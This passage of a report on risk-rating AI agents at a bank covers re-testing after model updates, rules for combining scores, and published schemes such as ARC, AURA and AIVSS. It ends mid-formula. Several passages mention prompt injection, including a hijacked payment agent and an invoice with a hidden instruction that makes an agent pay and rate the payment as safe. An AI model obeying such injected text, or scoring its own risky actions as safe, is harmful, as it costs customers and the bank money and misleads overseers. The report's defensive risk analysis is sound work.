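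A p-value doesn't measure severity, so someone should read all 14 new failures. Twelve might be unnecessary escalations, which only take up staff time, while two might be refunds to the wrong customer. A high p-value can also be misleading. If only three cases changed and all three got worse, the p-value would be 0.25, but the bank should still stop the update if the agent followed a fraudster's instructions in one of them.

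It also helps to group similar failures. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing software built on language models, argues that single failures are too fine a measure and overall averages too coarse. If nine of the 14 new failures involve joint accounts, the bank has probably found a specific weakness that it can fix. The bank can also run the old version twice and compare the results, to learn how many cases change without an update.

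### What a clean test leaves open

Even if the new version makes no serious errors in 300 runs, its true failure rate may be above zero. If it fails with probability p, the chance of 300 clean independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The rule of three generalizes this calculation and puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n clean runs.

A failure rate of 1% would mean about five bad refunds on a day with 500 refunds, worth up to $1,000. For the payment agent, it would mean one bad payment every two days, worth up to $10,000. The bank would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the payment agent's upper bound to one bad payment every 20 days.

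The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble live work. Sixty cases run five times each are much weaker evidence than 300 different cases, because an agent that handles a case correctly once will probably do so again. The rule is also of little use for judging the risk of attacks, since fraudsters look for inputs that the bank has not tested.

### Releasing the update and deciding on the rating

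After the test, the bank can give the new version a small share of live cases. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a team that ran the old and new versions of an agent side by side and shifted traffic gradually, to avoid interrupting tasks in progress. For a bank, the greater benefit is that any fault the test missed affects fewer customers.

If the new refund agent gets 5% of the daily limit, it can credit at most 25 refunds a day, worth $5,000 in total. This cap works only if the payment system enforces a separate limit for the new version. If both versions share one credential and one limit, a faulty new version could use up the full daily limit of 500 refunds.

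Giving the updated agent only a small share of the work also means that evidence takes longer to collect. The refund agent would need at least 12 days to make 300 refunds. The payment agent would make only two or three payments a day, so it would need about four months to reach the same number, and the supplier might retire the old model before then. The bank should therefore do more of the payment agent's testing in a copy of its systems.

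The bank can keep the rating if it finds no new serious failures and neither the agent's permissions nor the bank's ability to recover losses has changed, but it should still record a new baseline. It should change the rating if the test shows that the old one was based on a mistake, for example if the new version uses the uncapped route through the accounts system described earlier. If a serious failure remains unexplained, or the old model is retired before the test is finished, the bank should suspend the rating. The agent could then prepare refunds for an employee to approve, but could not issue them itself.

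### Which changes need a new rating

In a full new rating, the bank reviews permissions and reversibility, reruns every case and records a new baseline. In a partial test, it reruns the cases that the change is likely to affect, plus a fixed set of cases where failure would be serious. The following division between the two seems sensible.

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or signs of a silent change | Full rating | Any behaviour may change |
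| New tool, higher limit or wider access | Full rating | The agent can do more harm even if it behaves as before |
| New job or type of customer | Full rating | The old cases no longer represent the work |
| New source of text that outsiders can write | Full rating | It opens a route for prompt injection |
| Edit to the system prompt | Partial test, unless it affects limits, refusals or escalation | Most edits concern a few tasks |
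| New tool description or interface | Partial test | The effects mostly involve that tool |
| Narrower permission | Partial test | Possible harm falls, but the agent may fail or try another route |
| Routine revision of documents | Partial test | Only some cases use them |
| Growth of memory | Partial test on a schedule | Memory changes too often to test each time |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* is stricter and proposes rerunning the whole set of tests after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the way the system ranks retrieved documents, and after major updates to the documents.

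A bank can learn that an update is minor only by testing it, which is a reason to do a full rating for every new model. Some banks may object that updates are frequent and sometimes minor. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash through 3.8 Flash within three and a half months in 2026, and the last of these updates broke few of the grades that Yu and colleagues checked. But most of the work is computer time, and staff need to read only the cases that changed. If permissions and reversibility are the same as before, reviewing them should be quick.

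Some evidence also supports treating prompt edits more lightly. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that coding agents' results and behaviour depended more on the model than on the framework, the software that supplies its prompts and tools. However, Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in one framework and 92% in another. Such a difference can matter at a bank, where a limit may apply to one tool but not another.

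A bad prompt can also reach customers without anyone intending it. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts went live in Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. If a bank finds a prompt edit that nobody approved, it should suspend the agent before testing anything.

When a tool changes, the partial test should include cases where the agent should not use it, because a new description may lead the agent to call the tool when the old one did not. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* suggests that a model update is more likely to break an agent's output format than its reasoning. Software can detect format errors automatically, so this part of the test takes little effort.

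Like gradual drift, small edits can add up unnoticed, so each partial test should compare the agent with the configuration that last received a full rating. The bank should also rerun all 400 cases from time to time, even if no single change requires it.

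## Combining the three measures into one rating

Once a bank has measured an agent's permissions, reversibility and drift, it still needs to assign a single tier. The three measurements come in different units: dollars and tools for permissions, the share of a loss that the bank recovers for reversibility, and alarms or PSI values for drift. The usual solution is to convert each one to a score, say from 1 to 5, and combine the scores. The choice of combining rule matters because common rules rank the same three agents in different orders.

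### Three agents under five rules

Suppose the bank uses the following invented scale, on which 5 is the riskiest score for each measure. Scores of 2 and 4 fall in between, and each step up in permissions represents ten times as much money.

| Score | Permissions: most money the agent can reach in a day | Irreversibility | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $1,000 | Exact undo | No alarm since the baseline |
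| 3 | $10,000 to $100,000 | The bank can take the money back if it is still there | A lasting, moderate change |
| 5 | Over $1 million | The bank has no right to the money | A large change in most of what the agent does |

The drafting agent can't move money and its drafts are easy to restore, but those drafts have changed greatly since the bank approved it. The refund agent is in the middle on all three measures. The payment agent can reach $3.5 million a day if we count the supplier payments described earlier, and it can't recall an instant payment, but it behaves exactly as it did when the bank tested it.

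| Invented agent | Permissions | Irreversibility | Drift | Sum | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Refund agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| Payment agent | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 25 | 5 |

Adding the three scores ranks the agents sensibly, but the gaps between them are small. Five of the drafting agent's seven points come from drift. The payment agent scores four points below the maximum because its behaviour is steady. If the refund agent's drift score rose to 5, it would tie with the payment agent at 11, although it could still give away only $100,000 a day.

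Changing the weights can't fully fix this. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that any weighted average can hide a failure on a critical measure. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the proof is general. Suppose one system scores a perfect 1 on two measures and 0 on a third, critical one. With equal weights, it averages 0.67, while a system that scores 0.6 on all three averages 0.60, so the system that fails completely on the critical measure gets the higher rating. Giving that measure more weight lowers the first system's average, but it would still rate higher than a system with low enough scores on all three.

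Multiplying the scores gives the strangest result, ranking the refund agent above the payment agent. A drift score of 1 instead of 3 cuts the payment agent's product to a third. Multiplying makes sense in principle because expected loss is the chance of a failure times the loss it would cause. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) expresses an agent's expected harm as the probability of a harmful action × its severity × its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. But a drift score isn't the probability of a harmful action, because an agent can be dangerous without drifting.

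Multiplying can mislead even with real probabilities. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a customer-service agent for which an attack simultaneously made harmful actions more likely, recovery harder and the blast radius wider. The product of the three averages put the expected loss at $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the size of the gap means little. However, these three changes could realistically happen together, because a hijacked payment agent would probably misbehave, use its full limits and send money out of reach within the same hour.

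Ranking agents by the product of their scores also gives different results depending on whether high scores mean risk or safety. If the bank rated safety instead of risk, by turning each score x into 6 − x, the products would be 25 for the drafting agent, 27 for the refund agent and 5 for the payment agent. The payment agent would then rate as by far the least safe, and the refund agent as the safest. A sum ranks the agents the same way on either scale, provided that high scores mean risk on every measure or safety on every measure. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) don't meet this condition in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*. They add a reversibility score to a risk total, and give a fraud-screening agent 1 out of 3 because customers can't undo the harm it does, so the agent's risk score is lower because the harm is hard to undo.

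Using the maximum of the three scores keeps a serious score from being averaged away, but it gives the drafting agent the same rating as the payment agent. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) defends the maximum for cases where any single factor can lead to unchecked harm. Drift alone can't do this, since the drafting agent can't send anything however much its behaviour changes.

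The maximum also rises as a bank adds more factors. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a scheme that places an agent in the highest-risk tier if any one of its twelve scores is high. If each score had a one-in-ten chance of being high, independently of the others, 72% of agents would land in that tier. That is about twice the share at which bankers consider a higher-risk tier too broad to be useful.

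A lookup table avoids arithmetic altogether. The bank decides what tier each combination deserves and writes it down.

| | Irreversibility 1–2 | Irreversibility 3 | Irreversibility 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions 1–2 | Lowest-risk | Lowest-risk | Middle |
| Permissions 3 | Lowest-risk | Middle | Highest-risk |
| Permissions 4–5 | Middle | Highest-risk | Highest-risk |

The table puts the drafting agent in the lowest-risk tier, the refund agent in the middle and the payment agent in the highest-risk tier. Anyone who disagrees can dispute a specific cell, which is much harder to do with a weight of 0.35. But the table has to stay small, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Three scores from 1 to 5 have 125 combinations, and twelve scores with three levels each have more than half a million.

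A gate is a condition that sets an agent's risk tier regardless of its other scores. For example, the bank could put an agent in the highest-risk tier if it can send more than $50,000 a day that the bank has no right to recover. The payment agent meets this condition, so it belongs in that tier even if its behaviour is steady. Lonkar recommends checking gates first and using a weighted score only to rank the systems that pass them.

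A gate can also require a change to the agent, and Nagaraj and Lee show how to calculate when this is necessary. Suppose that in the worst case there is a 0.1% chance on any day that the payment agent loses $450,000 for good. The average loss over the worst 1% of days is then at least

$450,000 × 0.1% / 1% = $45,000.

If the bank accepts an average loss of at most $20,000, the agent fails. Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring and recovery can't fix this, so the bank has to prevent the loss, for instance by sending large payments through a separate system with its own approval. Their proof assumes that nobody can stop the payment in time. If an employee reviewed each payment beforehand and caught half the bad ones, the average loss would fall to $22,500, and a slightly better reviewer would bring it within the limit.

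A gate's weakness is its sharp cutoff. An agent limited to $49,000 a day falls below the $50,000 gate, and a team could split one payment agent into ten that each fall below it. The bank should therefore apply the gate to the combined limits of agents that do the same job. With that precaution, a small table plus one or two gates would suit the three agents better than any formula.

### Drift as a trigger

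All the odd results above come from the drift score. Without it, every rule ranks the agents in the same order. The permissions and irreversibility scores have products of 1, 9 and 25, sums of 2, 6 and 10, and maxima of 1, 3 and 5. Together, the two scores represent exposure, which is the harm an agent could do before someone stops it, minus what the bank can recover.

The bank can then set each agent's tier by its exposure and use drift to decide when to act. It should respond more strongly to drift in agents with more exposure.

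| Exposure (product) | Moderate drift | Large drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (drafting agent) | Record it for the next review | Re-test |
| 9 (refund agent) | Re-test | Move to the highest-risk tier, with lower limits, until the re-test is complete |
| 25 (payment agent) | Suspend payments and re-test | Suspend the agent and rate it again from the start |

In the example, the drafting and refund agents would each get a re-test. The payment agent would carry on, but its first alarm would stop it from sending money.

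One argument for this arrangement is that drift can change every day, and a bank can't plan a year's testing around a tier that changes every week. *Recursive Governance* similarly keeps an agent's tier separate from the decision to quarantine it, because no highest-risk agent could ever run if that rating alone were enough to stop it.

A drift score is also a poor measure of risk. A new agent has had no time to drift, so it gets the safest possible score when the bank knows least about it. And the bank can reset any agent's score to 1 by recording a new baseline, even if the agent is no safer than before.

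The case against using drift only as a trigger is that it carries information about likelihood, which a slow re-rating loses. Suppose that 2% of payment agents develop a serious fault in a given quarter, and that a drift alarm goes off for 60% of the faulty agents and 6% of the sound ones. The chance that an agent with an alarm is faulty is

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.06) = 17%.

For an agent without an alarm, it is less than 1%. If both agents stay in the same tier, they get the same amount of testing for the rest of the year, apart from one re-test that may have missed the fault. Small changes also don't set off a trigger, so an agent that stays just below the threshold every month gets the same treatment as one that never changes.

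This objection is serious, but a bank can answer most of it without adding drift to the score. It can record every alarm and near-alarm and use that record when it next reviews the tier. It can also keep a temporarily raised tier in place until the agent has gone, say, 90 days without an alarm, so that one clean re-test isn't enough to lower it.

Another compromise is to score how easily an agent's behaviour can change. Aldridge and Krawciw include such a factor, based on how often a system retrains or updates. A bank knows this frequency before the agent starts work, so the factor is easier to include in a tier than measured drift. It can't replace exposure, though. They point out that a score based only on autonomy and changeability would have missed a heavily indebted hedge fund, run by people, that had to sell all its public shares in July 2026.

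### Why arithmetic on ranks goes wrong

Leaving out drift doesn't solve every problem, because permissions and irreversibility are still ordinal scores, which rank the levels but don't measure the distances between them. A score of 4 means more risk than a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as much. The bank could equally well label its five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and that would change the results.

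| Invented agent | Sum, levels 1–5 | Sum, new labels | Product, levels 1–5 | Product, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent | 7 | 18 | 5 | 16 |
| Refund agent | 9 | 12 | 27 | 64 |
| Payment agent | 11 | 33 | 25 | 256 |

The drafting agent now has a higher sum than the refund agent, and the payment agent has the highest product, although the bank has learned nothing new about any of them. Maxima, lookup tables and gates give the same results under the new labels, because they use only the order of the levels.

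Measures with equal weights can also have unequal influence on the rating. Suppose every agent in a department scores 3 or 4 for permissions and 3 for irreversibility, but their drift scores run from 1 to 5. In a sum with equal weights, the ranking will depend almost entirely on drift, because it is the only score that varies much. To find each measure's real influence, the bank has to check how much the scores vary across its own agents.

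Double counting also adds hidden weight. The tool score in *Recursive Governance* gives an irreversible write twice the weight of a reversible one, so a bank that used it for permissions and then added an irreversibility score would count reversibility twice. Detection time can also be counted twice, once under reversibility because it affects how much money the bank recovers, and once under drift because it depends on how well the bank monitors drift.

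Scores also compress large differences. The payment agent's exposure of 25 is less than three times the refund agent's 9, but its unrecovered loss in dollars after one day is 45 times as large, or 315 times with the misdirected supplier payments. Because permissions are scored in bands, an agent that can move $110,000 a day gets the same permissions score as one that can move $1 million, but a higher score than one that can move $99,000.

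The best-known criticism of such scores concerns risk matrices, tables that assign a priority to each combination of frequency and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. The matrices can also give the higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

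Suppose a bank rates an agent "high" if it makes more than 50 errors a year and they cost more than $5,000 each on average. It rates the agent "medium" if only one of these is true and "low" if neither is. An agent that makes 40 errors at $4,000 each costs the bank $160,000 a year and gets a "low". One that makes 60 errors at $1,000 each costs $60,000 and gets a "medium".

Cox shows that when more severe problems tend to be less frequent, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. That pattern is likely among a bank's agents, because a sensible bank allows fewer changes to the agents that can do the most harm. In the three-agent example, permissions rise from 1 to 3 to 5 as drift falls from 5 to 3 to 1.

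Engineers have had a similar argument about the risk priority number. They calculate it by rating the severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection of each way a product could fail, each from 1 to 10, and multiplying the three ratings. Wheeler (2011) describes in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* how teams often then work on the problem with the largest number. A failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, less than a moderate nuisance at 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls the method easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

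The products are also spread unevenly across their range. Three scores from 1 to 5 can give only 30 different products between 1 and 125, and 80 of the 125 combinations fall in the bottom fifth of that range. The payment agent is one of those 80, even though it has the worst possible score on two of the three measures.

Carmakers have moved away from multiplying the three ratings. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a vendor's guide, the handbook of the US and German industry bodies now combines them in a lookup table, like the one above, so that low ratings on the other two measures can't cancel out a high severity.

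### The defence of simple scores

Critics disagree about whether to give up scoring. Cox concludes only that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. Krisper (2021) lists 24 problems in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods.

But the numbers often don't exist. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a way of ranking AI harms, cites research on cyber and operational risk in which ordinal scales gave reproducible priorities when data were scarce. Reproducible priorities can still be wrong, but they let a bank explain why two similar agents are in the same tier. People who run risk workshops also value matrices for prompting useful discussion, sometimes more than for the rating.

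Quantitative methods are also hard to apply to agents. Nagaraj and Lee built a fully quantitative model but describe estimating its inputs as the main unsolved problem. Serious incidents are rare and attackers keep changing their methods, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future risk. A precise probability based on three incidents could mislead a bank more than a score of 4, because people are more likely to trust the probability.

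Some scores also have a better basis than the general criticism implies. In the UK's National Risk Register, each likelihood category covers a range five times higher than the one before. When every step multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed amount, adding scores corresponds to multiplying the quantities, as an estimate of expected loss requires. The invented permissions scale has this property, with each step representing a tenfold increase. If the irreversibility scale had it too, the exposure sums of 2, 6 and 10 would be easier to justify than the products of 1, 9 and 25. Each step in the drift score would also need to multiply the likelihood of harm by a fixed amount, and nobody has measured this for agents.

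A bank can also use the ranks without doing arithmetic on them. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, rank failures from verbal ratings without converting the ratings into arbitrary numbers.

Whichever method a bank chooses, it should check the results. Weather forecasters used risk matrices for warnings without an objective way to evaluate them, and *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a framework that includes one. A bank could compare its tiers with what happened over the following year. It would probably have too few large losses to compare, but it could count failed re-tests, near misses and wrong payments. It would have to allow for the highest-risk tier being tested more closely, since closer testing alone finds more faults.

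The bank should use dollar figures where it has them and ranks elsewhere. The unrecovered-loss formula gives dollar figures for the refund and payment agents, so converting them to scores only discards information. The disclosure of customer data has no agreed price, so a well-defined scale is probably the best measure available.

### When raters disagree

Cox also warns that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk. This is a particular danger with reversibility, which the annotators in the phone-app study often disagreed about.

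To find out how serious the problem is, the bank can have two people rate the same agents separately. Suppose they rate 50 agents and choose the same tier for 35 of them, or 70%. Some of this agreement is luck. If each puts 60% of agents in the lowest-risk tier, 30% in the middle and 10% in the highest-risk tier, they would agree by chance on

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters achieve:

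(0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 is too low for a rating that decides how the bank tests its agents. The bank should also review each of the 15 disagreements, because a disagreement over whether the payment agent belongs in the middle or highest-risk tier matters far more than one over which of the two lower-risk tiers suits the drafting agent.

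Averaging two raters' scores would hide why they disagree. Lonkar separates rater mistakes from unclear evidence, unclear definitions and contradictions in the source material, and advises keeping the original ratings after someone settles the dispute. If one person scores the refund agent's irreversibility as 2 and another as 4, the first may be imagining a customer who leaves the refund in the account, and the second a customer who withdraws it the same day. The bank can settle this by looking up how quickly customers withdraw refunds.

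High agreement between raters isn't always reassuring either, because two cautious raters could agree perfectly by giving every agent a 3. A review of oil-industry papers in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, lists this tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, called "centering bias", among the known faults of risk matrices. Concrete definitions help, because a rater can check whether an agent can reach more than $1 million a day but can only guess whether its permissions are "very broad".

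### Testing the weights

If a bank does use a weighted score, Lonkar recommends publishing the weights before the evaluation and then testing plausible alternatives. Otherwise, someone who wants an agent in a lower-risk tier can adjust the weights until it gets there.

If drift has weight w and the other two scores share the remaining 1 − w, the weighted averages are 1 + 4w for the drafting agent, 3 for the refund agent and 5 − 4w for the payment agent.

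| Weight on drift | Drafting agent | Refund agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 33% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The order of the agents stays the same until drift has half the weight, but their tiers are less stable. If the highest-risk tier starts at an average of 4, the payment agent is in it only while drift has a weight of 25% or less, so equal weights would leave it out.

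The bank can also try every possible set of weights instead of a few. If all sets are equally likely, the payment agent outranks the refund agent in 75% of them but reaches the highest-risk tier in only 44%. Many of those sets would be absurd, such as one with 90% of the weight on drift, so the bank should first agree on a plausible range for each weight.

A weighted product is very sensitive to the weights. The payment agent outranks the refund agent only if drift has a weight below about 32%. Equal weights give drift 33%, so the odd result in the first example depends on a difference of less than two percentage points.

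The next test is to change each score by one point, since raters often differ by that much. If the refund agent's drift fell from 3 to 2, its product would drop from 27 to 18 and the payment agent would outrank it. If the payment agent's drift rose from 1 to 2, its product would double to 50. A bank shouldn't use a ranking that changes this easily to decide how to spend its testing budget.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends testing the combining rule as well as the inputs. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) lets readers see some of this by moving a slider that sets how much a model's capability counts against its safety, which changes the grade. A bank's risk committee could use a similar display to see which agents change tier across reasonable settings. A person should then assign each of those agents to the higher-risk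 of its possible tiers unless there is a documented reason not to.

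## Published scoring schemes for AI agents

A bank can start from a published scheme for scoring agents, in which researchers and security specialists have already chosen many of the inputs, weights and thresholds. Of the four schemes below, two give a tier to a whole agent, one scores a single action, and one scores a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

### Two schemes that rate a whole agent

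Liu and colleagues at the Responsible AI Institute published the Agent Risk Classification framework (ARC) in July 2026 for organisations that build their own agents. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, five of which matter most for the three invented agents.

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts, but a person can intervene | Nobody oversees it in real time |
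| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Has full authority to carry out transactions |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The whole organisation or the public |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible, or sets off further effects |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Internal or confidential data | Regulated data or the organisation's most valuable data |

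The other seven cover how widely the agent's decisions apply, whether errors can build up over a chain of actions, how many systems the agent reaches, what it remembers, whether it controls other agents, whether harm can accumulate from small pieces of information, and how data can leave.

ARC puts an agent in its highest-risk tier, Tier 3, if the agent scores 3 on any dimension or if people can only watch what it does. An agent whose highest score is 2 goes into the middle tier, and only an agent that scores 1 on every dimension can be in the lowest-risk tier. ARC also averages the twelve scores, but the average can't change an agent's tier, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate the lower two. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2, which already puts the agent in the middle tier. ARC therefore works like the maximum rule described earlier.

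The assessor also fills in a checklist that includes whether the agent processes financial transactions. The answers affect which controls ARC recommends but not the tier. The controls range from documentation and audit logs in the lowest-risk tier to outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval in the highest.

The Degree of Autonomy score in *Recursive Governance* uses a formula instead:

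R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T,

where I is impact, A is autonomy and T is the weighted tool complexity score described earlier. Impact runs from 1 to 10. A system that only looks up information scores 1, one that makes recommendations to a person with real authority scores 5, and one that writes directly to a trading or credit-decision system without confirmation scores 10. The business that owns the agent proposes the number, and the chief risk officer or a delegate has to countersign it. This is a sensible check, because the business has a reason to prefer a low score.

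Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. At 3, staff review the day's actions afterwards. At 4, they see only the exceptions the agent escalates.

The maximum R is 38. The highest-risk tier starts at 28.5 (75% of the maximum) and the middle tier at 15.2 (40%). *Recursive Governance* calls its highest-risk tier Tier 1, but ARC's Tier 1 is the lowest-risk, so a bank that used both schemes would have to avoid confusing the two.

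### Where the two schemes put the refund agent

Under ARC's definitions, the refund agent belongs in the highest-risk tier for two reasons, either of which is enough. It deals with the public, which gives it a 3 for blast radius, and it reads customer accounts, which are regulated data at most banks. The $200 cap doesn't change the tier, and neither would a lower one, because the agent would still deal with the public.

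For the Degree of Autonomy score, suppose that the agent escalates difficult cases and nobody reviews the rest, so A is 4. An impact of 6 seems reasonable, since the agent does more than recommend but can't move large sums. If refunds count as irreversible, T is 5.5 and

R = 0.6 × (6 × 4) + 0.4 × 5.5 = 16.6,

which puts the agent in the middle tier. The same method gives scores for the other two agents.

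| Invented agent | I | A | T | R | Degree of Autonomy tier | ARC tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Lowest-risk | Middle |
| Refund agent | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 16.6 | Middle | Highest-risk |
| Payment agent | 10 | 4 | 7.5 | 27.0 | Middle | Highest-risk |

The schemes rate every agent differently. ARC's tier depends on the worst category an agent falls into, so dealing with the public counts as much as sending irreversible payments. The Degree of Autonomy score depends mostly on how much harm the business thinks the agent could do, multiplied by how little human supervision it gets.

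More worryingly for a bank, each scheme puts the refund and payment agents in the same tier, although the payment agent could lose the bank far more money. ARC cannot score the payment agent above 3. The Degree of Autonomy scheme gives the two agents different scores, but the payment agent's is 1.5 points short of the highest-risk tier. At an autonomy of 4, even the maximum impact contributes only 24 points, so an agent also needs a tool score of at least 11.25 to reach that tier.

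The payment agent could reach that score without gaining new abilities. If a programmer splits its payee tool into three, as in the earlier example, T rises to 12.5 and R to 29.0, which moves the agent into the highest-risk tier. *Recursive Governance* claims to prove that the breadth of an agent's tools alone can never raise its tier, but it shows only that tools contribute at most 8 points, too few to lift an agent out of the lowest-risk tier by themselves. Those points can still move an agent across a cutoff if its score is already close.

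The refund agent is close to a cutoff too. If the business scored its impact as 5 instead of 6, R would be 14.2 and the agent would be in the lowest-risk tier. It would also be in that tier if staff began to review its refunds every day, because A would fall to 3 and R to 13.0. *Recursive Governance* calls R an inherent risk score, but human review is a control. Including it in the score can cause the instability that Kiritz and colleagues warned about.

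ARC's result also depends on the assessor. Liu and colleagues give sample scores for agents that carry out purchases, payments and claims. They score such an agent 1 for action authority, the level for systems that only read or advise, and 1 for reversibility. Its highest score is 2, which puts it in the middle tier. Under ARC's definitions, an agent with full authority to make payments should score 3 and be in the highest-risk tier. A bank that copied the sample scores would put its payment agent one tier lower than a bank that applied the definitions.

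### When one agent depends on another

Agents often use one another's output, so a fault in one can affect the rest. ARC therefore gives a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member. *Recursive Governance* does not change each agent's tier but adds a directed graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. If an agent fails its behavioural tests, the bank blocks every agent that uses its output, directly or through other agents.

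Suppose the payment agent follows instructions in the drafting agent's drafts. If the drafting agent fails a test, the bank stops both agents but leaves the refund agent running. This is useful because the drafting agent's own score of 3.0 doesn't reflect that it could affect payments.

A second number shows how deeply an agent is involved in the failure:

composite score = R + 15 × failed agents upstream + 5 × blocked agents upstream.

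For the payment agent, this gives 27 + 15 = 42. The composite score helps staff decide where to look first, but it doesn't determine which agents the bank blocks.

The graph also determines what happens when an agent's behaviour drifts. When the bank suspends an agent because of drift, it also blocks everything downstream. A smaller alarm affects other agents only if the review misses its deadline, which is two days for an agent in the highest-risk tier, five in the middle tier and 14 in the lowest. Drift can therefore stop a whole chain of agents without changing any agent's tier, which is close to the earlier recommendation to use drift as a trigger.

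Blocking every agent that depends on a failed one is simple but crude. It stops agents that take one unimportant field from the failed agent as well as those that rely on it for every decision. If dozens of agents use the same look-up agent, a false alarm about that agent could halt much of the bank's automated work. The bank could reduce this problem by recording which dependencies matter and letting agents keep running when only unimportant ones fail.

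The map can also miss links, because it contains only registered agents and the connections their developers declare. The supplier system that relies on the payment agent's payee records isn't an agent, so it would not appear. The map doesn't show when agents share a language model either. *Recursive Governance* covers that case with a separate rule. When a model changes, the rule suspends each agent that uses it until that agent passes its tests again.

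Some agents call each other in a loop, which would leave no clear order for working out which agents to block. To avoid this, the paper treats each pass through the loop as a separate copy of the agents, up to a fixed number of passes. This makes the map larger but keeps the method the same.

### Rating a single action

A tier covers everything an agent does, but some of its actions are much riskier than others. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes scoring each action in its context, which could distinguish a $20 refund to a long-standing customer from a $200 refund to an account opened yesterday.

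The assessor first chooses dimensions of risk, such as privacy or reversibility, and lists the relevant facts about the situation, which AURA calls contexts. A language model then gives each combination a risk score between 0 and 1, and a person can correct it. The gamma score is the weighted average:

γ = 100 × Σ u_d × (Σ p_c × s_cd) / Σ u_d,

where s_cd is the score for dimension d in context c, u_d is the weight of the dimension, and p_c is the weight of the context within that dimension. The context weights add up to 1. Under the sample thresholds, an action below 30 goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 gets extra safeguards, and one above 60 goes to a person.

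Take the $200 refund to the new account, with fraud and irreversibility as two dimensions of equal weight. The invented scores for fraud are 0.9 because the account is new and 0.1 because the request came during business hours, which average 0.5. If irreversibility also scores 0.5, then

γ = 100 × (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 50,

and the refund gets extra safeguards. But if the assessor never lists the time of day, fraud scores 0.9, γ rises to 70 and the refund goes to a person. Adding a harmless fact has made the same refund look safer.

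AURA partly remedies this by also measuring how unevenly the scores are spread. It multiplies their weighted standard deviation by 200 to get a concentration coefficient from 0 to 100. For the refund, which has a γ of 50, the coefficient is 57, a sign that a few combinations account for most of the risk. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing such outliers even if the average is low. A bank that used AURA should make this review a fixed rule, because an action with a γ below 30 would otherwise go ahead automatically.

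One suggested weighting gives 50% to core dimensions, 40% to industry-specific ones and 10% to action-specific ones. The core dimensions come from 11 governance frameworks and include transparency, fairness and privacy, but not reversibility. If a bank treated irreversibility as action-specific, a payment it could never recover would gain at most 10 points out of 100 for being irreversible.

The assessor chooses AURA's dimensions and weights, so two banks could follow its published rules correctly and give the refund agent different scores. The scheme is better suited to deciding which of an agent's actions need approval than to comparing agents.

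AURA also lets an agent score its own actions while it works. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that language models are not reliable enough to evaluate risk alone in most settings, so people can review and override the scores. For a payment agent, a separate model should at least do the scoring, because an instruction hidden in an invoice might otherwise cause the agent both to send the money and to rate the payment as safe.

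### Rating a security flaw

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security flaws, publishes a scoring system called AIVSS. Huang (2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Spektion, a security vendor, still described the system as version 0.8 in mid-2026.

AIVSS starts with the score that security teams already give a flaw under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. It then adds an amount for the features of the agent that could make the flaw more harmful:

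uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × t,

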